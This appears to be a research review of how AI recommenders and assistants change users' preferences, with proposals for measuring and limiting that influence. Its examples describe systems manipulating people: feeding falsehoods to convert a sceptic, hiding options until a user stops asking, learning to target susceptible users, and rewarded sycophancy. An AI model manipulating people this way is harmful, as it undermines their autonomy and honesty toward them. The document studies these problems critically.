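None of the eight objectives directly accounts for how people want their own preferences to change. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes. Alice wanted her present preference to overrule a later one when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. In the dynamic-reward model, a reward function scores only what happens, so it can represent such wishes only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting it also score the change from one reward function to another. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. When tired, Diana might dislike the nudge but still want to become someone who enjoys exercise, whereas Bob, a sceptic, would hate to become a believer.

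These preferences can also change. After his conversion, Bob may be grateful to the system for changing his mind, and then we have to ask whether his earlier or later view of the conversion should count. One reply is that people's deeper commitments are harder to change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research that describes values and personal identity as more lasting than momentary wants. That makes them a better guide over a few weeks, but a system that talks to someone for years may have time to change them as well.

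### What a better-informed person would want

Another answer is to serve the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea through "ideal observer" theories in ethics, one of which imagines a judge who is fully informed, impartial and calm. If Bob became a believer because the system fed him falsehoods, this approach would disregard his new preferences.

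Nobody can become such an observer, so nobody can report what the observer would want. Developers would have to infer this from ordinary people's judgements, which requires assumptions about those people's mistakes that behaviour alone can't confirm. Being well informed may not settle which preferences to serve either. Diana could know all there is to know about exercise and still want to stay on the couch when she is tired.

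Kanwal and Tran propose a more modest version, in which the system only has to avoid making people's factual errors worse. It applies to beliefs that shape preferences and excludes moral disagreements. They cite their own earlier finding that students' educational preferences changed when researchers corrected inaccurate beliefs about learning. This rule would forbid converting Bob with false claims, but it would still let an assistant steer Maya towards the station by choosing which true statements to mention.

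### Parfit and Pettigrew on changing selves

Parfit doubted that anyone can judge a life from outside time, because every judgement comes from some moment within it. Carroll and colleagues summarise two theories of rational choice discussed in his *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under present-aim theory, people should act on their current aims, without giving special weight to later ones. Under self-interest theory, they should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they now want.

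Present-aim theory is close to initial reward, particularly if the assistant makes a new plan from the person's current preferences at every step. Replanning would help Derek, since the assistant would stop encouraging him once he disliked being a poet. But it wouldn't help Bob after his conversion, because his current aim would be to see more conspiracy content. Self-interest theory could be a basis for condemning the conversion, but only with an account of what is best for Bob in the long run, which is the question in dispute.

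Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes compromising between a person's different selves by taking a weighted average of their utility functions. If Bob the believer gets weight w and Bob the sceptic gets 1 − w, showing conspiracy content is worth 200w − 100 per step and doing nothing is worth 10 − 110w, so showing the content is better when w exceeds about 0.35.

The numbers don't determine what w should be. Carroll and colleagues add that setting new weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans. They also question whether the weights are separate from the scores. Bob's −100 may already reflect how much he would mind becoming a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case it is unclear what the weight adds. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who has argued that there is no rational basis for choices that change the self, was not convinced by the proposal either. In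 the proposal's defence, people have to make such choices, and explicit weights at least show how they are trading one self against another. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward despite these problems.

Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge, which steers people towards a choice without forcing them, is legitimate if it leaves them better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew pointed out that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to policies with many steps and to every preference the person could reach. Both his test and the extended one protect Bob, and both rule out nudging Diana, because she would refuse while she was tired.

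### Norms for the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for any system with a broad range of tasks. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and conflict across situations. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would have to meet the standards of a good assistant.

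This approach can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that the scores leave out. A good personal trainer pushes a client who signed up to be pushed, even when she grumbles, and a good news service doesn't encourage false beliefs, even if its readers come to enjoy them. Neither judgement requires comparing a person's earlier scores with their later ones.

But the role doesn't always determine what the assistant should do. Some people would say that a good assistant holds Alice to her original request, and others that it orders the fast food. People also disagree about who should write the standards, and AI systems could influence public opinion about them just as they influence individual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that values are contested. They favour methods based on agreement over adding up everyone's preferences, and would allow different standards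 for different systems. Alice could then choose an assistant whose rules on such requests she knew in advance, although that gives extra weight to her preferences at the time she chose.

### Limits on how much a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran think that the Pareto rule would often recommend inaction in real settings. They regard influence as unavoidable and not always bad, so they propose to limit it. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the system must satisfy

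Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a limit at each step. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For an AI tutor, it could be the effect of a human tutor.

Suppose a film service has a yearly budget of 20 percentage points and a monthly limit of 5 for changes in how often its users prefer documentaries. If it raises that figure by 5 points in the first month, then does nothing more and its users keep their new taste, it still uses up the budget in four months, because the 5-point difference counts again each month. The budget therefore limits how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. That would be a strange rule for a tutor, whose purpose is to bring about lasting change, unless the baseline includes a similar change.

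The formulas also miss some of what they are meant to control. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline, so preferences could move the whole permitted distance in a single step. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influence whose possible effects cancel out. If a chatbot made an undecided voter equally likely to become a firm supporter or a firm opponent of a tax, her expected position might not change. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it doesn't rely on averages.

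A more basic objection is that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is good. A small push towards self-harm is worse than a large one towards exercise. Kanwal and Tran therefore add constraints beyond the rule about factual errors. The system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. People should also endorse the result afterwards, but a system could meet that condition by changing what they endorse, as with final reward.

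Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where preferences already involve serious harm, such as addiction or violence. They present the framework as a sketch and leave others to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the limits. For a film service or an assistant like Maya's, those choices would include how many points of lasting change in someone's taste to allow.

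## The studies and tools still needed

A limit on how far an assistant may change Maya's tastes is useful only if someone can measure the change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a "preference science" to study how preferences change. It would draw on psychology, economics, computer science, philosophy and law, and its experiments would have preference as the main outcome. Kanwal and Tran add that researchers will have to learn from data how preferences change, instead of assuming it. These proposals and the gaps described so far suggest five pieces of work: long trials, identification theory for preferences that respond to the learner, checks of simulated users against real people, a standard for acceptable influence, and outside access to companies' records.

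### Long trials that measure preferences

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, returned to the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues and looked at whether people would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, on topics assigned at random:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Change in points |
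|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | +6.5 |

The groups already differed on day 1, but the effect of the topic remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The trial had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so changes over the month may reflect trends in the wider population, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* points out. A general trend would probably have moved the non-personal group too, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between topics. Some of the shift may come from people discovering how supportive an AI can be. In shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with an AI raised people's opinion of its emotional support. The last survey was on day 28, too early to show whether the shift lasted.

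In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of repeated use from that of a single conversation. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, while 1,506 others talked to it once and returned a month later. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. People also became sadder each week about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. A one-day study would have overestimated how much people go on enjoying a warm chatbot and missed their growing attachment to it.

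The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of people choose documentaries without a film service's promotions and 45% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a two-sided 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. That comes to about 1,530.

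Suppose the promotions affect only 2% of users, but raise each one's chance of choosing a documentary by 50 percentage points. The average then rises by one point, from 40% to 41%, and detecting that rise takes about 37,800 people per group. A trial with 1,530 per group would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it, even though the promotions had strongly affected about 30 of its users. A trial that measures only the average can therefore miss large effects on a few people. If researchers knew beforehand who was susceptible, fewer than 20 such people per group would be enough. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to identify the susceptible 2% of simulated users, but researchers can't yet do this reliably with real people.

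Asking each person more questions also helps. If someone makes 50 choices before using the system and 50 afterwards, chance alone typically moves the share of documentaries they choose by about 10 points, so a 50-point jump stands out. Researchers could count these jumps in each group. A convincing trial would include people who don't use the system, ask everyone the same questions before, during and several months after use, and report individual changes as well as the average. A null result would also be useful, because if none of 1,530 users made such a jump, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of users make jumps that large.

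### Theory for a learner that changes what it measures

Most identification results assume that a preference stays still while the system measures it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* instead assumes that each recommendation moves the preference it reveals. It represents a person's taste p and a film q as arrows of length 1. The rating p·q is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After the person watches the film, her new taste points in the direction of

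p + η(p·q)q

where η is a positive number that measures how impressionable she is. She moves towards films she likes and away from films she dislikes. If η is 0.2 and she first rates a film 0.50, she will rate it 0.57 after one viewing and 0.96 after ten. A recommender built to earn high ratings therefore has little to learn, because it can find any film she mildly likes and keep showing it.

The paper gives conditions under which her ratings reveal her initial taste, but those conditions depend on the formula. It also cites evidence that people get bored with similar content, which would lower ratings. If her rating stayed at 0.50 after ten viewings, her taste might not have changed, or boredom might have offset a growing taste.

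*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* says a better formula could be borrowed from existing research on opinions and psychology or learned from data. Learning one is difficult because a recommender that keeps updating on its own results may have led its users to behave in ways that raise its score, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out.

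Random recommendations can separate a recommender's effects from other causes in a single round. A theory is still needed to establish which experiments are enough when every round changes the next, and how much users would lose from them. Suppose the best film is worth 7 points to someone and a random one is worth 5. If half her films are chosen at random, she loses 1 point per film on average. If a tenth are, she loses 0.2, but measuring the effect of the recommendations equally precisely takes 2.8 times as many films. Her total loss is a little over half as large, but her taste has almost three times as long to change, and the random films may change it too.

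A useful theorem would therefore state the smallest experiment that works, and how large the error could be if the assumed formula is somewhat wrong. Researchers could test the theorem on data from a randomised trial by giving the method only the data the theorem requires, then checking whether the method recovers the effect measured in the full trial.

### Simulated users checked against people

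Trials with people are slow, and some would be harmful, so researchers used simulated users to develop many of the methods described so far. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) argues that simulators need validation against real interactions, and that the requirements depend on what the simulator is for.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. A score from 0 to 100 combined six measures of behaviour, ratings and task success. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and seldom objected to mistakes, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the assistant too highly, and more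 capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

Simulated users need to match more than the average behaviour of real users if influence is concentrated in a few people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour and cites evidence that simulators obscure differences between demographic groups.

A simulator must also react as people do when the assistant behaves differently. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a user's stated position, and had language models write the user's next message:

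| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back against 21% of the assistant's challenges that were judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real people. If developers trained an assistant with simulated users like these, they could miss how strongly real people reward agreement. The evidence is preliminary because language models did all the labelling, the gap between Luna and real people almost disappeared with one of the two alternative judges, and the Claude results come from only 200 conversations.

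Simulators are better at ranking chatbots than at predicting individuals' judgements. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and had GPT-4o simulate each of them. The simulated people ranked four chatbots in roughly the right order overall, but they agreed with individuals' judgements much less than those individuals agreed with themselves.

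These comparisons mostly concern what people say and choose within conversations. A simulator used to study influence also needs preferences that change at a realistic speed. A good test would be whether it can predict the results of a long trial before they are published. For a trial like the one on warm chatbots, it would have to predict both the shrinking lead in engagement and the growing attachment.

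### A standard for acceptable influence

Even if developers can measure influence, they still have to decide which influence to allow. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They argue that any ethical standard has to consider what people want to want (their meta-preferences) and how people want their preferences to form.

Suppose Maya comes to like the area around the station. Her preference may have changed without the assistant's influence, perhaps because a friend moved there. If she had asked the assistant to help her become less fussy about noise, and it had suggested a few lively streets, most people would call the change permissible. If it had hidden the quiet hotels until she stopped asking for them, most people would call that manipulation. Her final preference is the same in all three cases, so a standard for judging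 such changes has to consider how she reached it.

Franklin and colleagues discuss several existing tests for objectionable influence. Under one, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Under another, unconscious influence is objectionable because people can't understand where the resulting preference came from. Under a third, it is objectionable to make good choices needlessly slow or complicated. These tests can give different results. For example, listing station hotels first may pass the third test because it doesn't make a quiet hotel much harder to book, but fail the first if it works because people choose the top result without reflecting.

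Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence still need numbers and a baseline. A standard would be progress if different assessors could apply it to the same records and mostly reach the same verdicts. Researchers could test such a standard by giving several panels, including users, the same conversations and measured preference changes. Agreement wouldn't prove that the standard was right, but developers can't base a launch decision on a rule that two panels interpret in opposite ways.

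### Access to deployment records

Companies hold much of the evidence needed for this work. Franklin and colleagues point out that companies' internal researchers have user data and can change a product quickly. They argue that experiments on users need ethical and legal protocols even when a company runs them for commercial reasons.

Outside researchers have three partial substitutes. WildChat is public, with personal information removed, but it doesn't show what users did after their conversations. The PRISM-X participants consented to having their old and new answers linked, but only 530 of the original 1,500 took part. OpenAI gave Shi and colleagues access to conversations from one trial, but such access depends on the company's willingness to grant it.

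Independent trials are possible but expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid the PRISM-X participants £12 an hour. At that rate, four weeks of short weekday conversations would cost about £30 per person, or £2.3 million for two groups of 37,800 each. A company with millions of users could make a similar comparison by giving some of them a different version. To check the result, outsiders would need to know which version each person had, how the company assigned it, and what the person chose later.

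These records are sensitive. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, and the warmer versions raised it. One safeguard would be to keep the conversations at the company, run approved analyses there and release only totals. But totals can hide the 2% of users who changed most, and a privacy rule that removes small groups would remove them. Researchers would need at least the spread of individual changes, and consent from anyone whose conversations they read. People who consent may differ from those who refuse. A good first result would be for an outside team that can publish without the company's approval to confirm or overturn one of the company's findings.

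### Would other work do more good?

Some evidence favours spending the effort on better static data instead. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one chatbot on each participant's own earlier ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred both to a generic chatbot and to one given only a written description of the participant, even though the ratings were two years old. The individually trained chatbot was only slightly better than the pooled one, so a developer might get most of the benefit by collecting ratings once from a more varied group. However, both trained chatbots also became more sycophantic and more eager for a relationship, and participants rewarded these traits in short tests. More varied ratings don't solve that problem if people give them straight after a conversation.

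Others would start with written principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards suited to a system's role, which don't require a complete theory of how preferences change. Developers can already forbid an assistant to lie or hide options, regardless of the results of the long trials. Kanwal and Tran also accept that simpler methods may be enough for systems whose influence is small and brief.

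This is a strong argument for rules against conduct that is wrong whatever its effects, but a weaker one for rules about conduct that is harmless in small amounts. For example, a rule that an assistant should be friendly leaves open how friendly it should be. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, people liked the moderately warm versions best and also became most attached to them. A developer who set the level by users' immediate reactions would probably choose the one that made people most attached.
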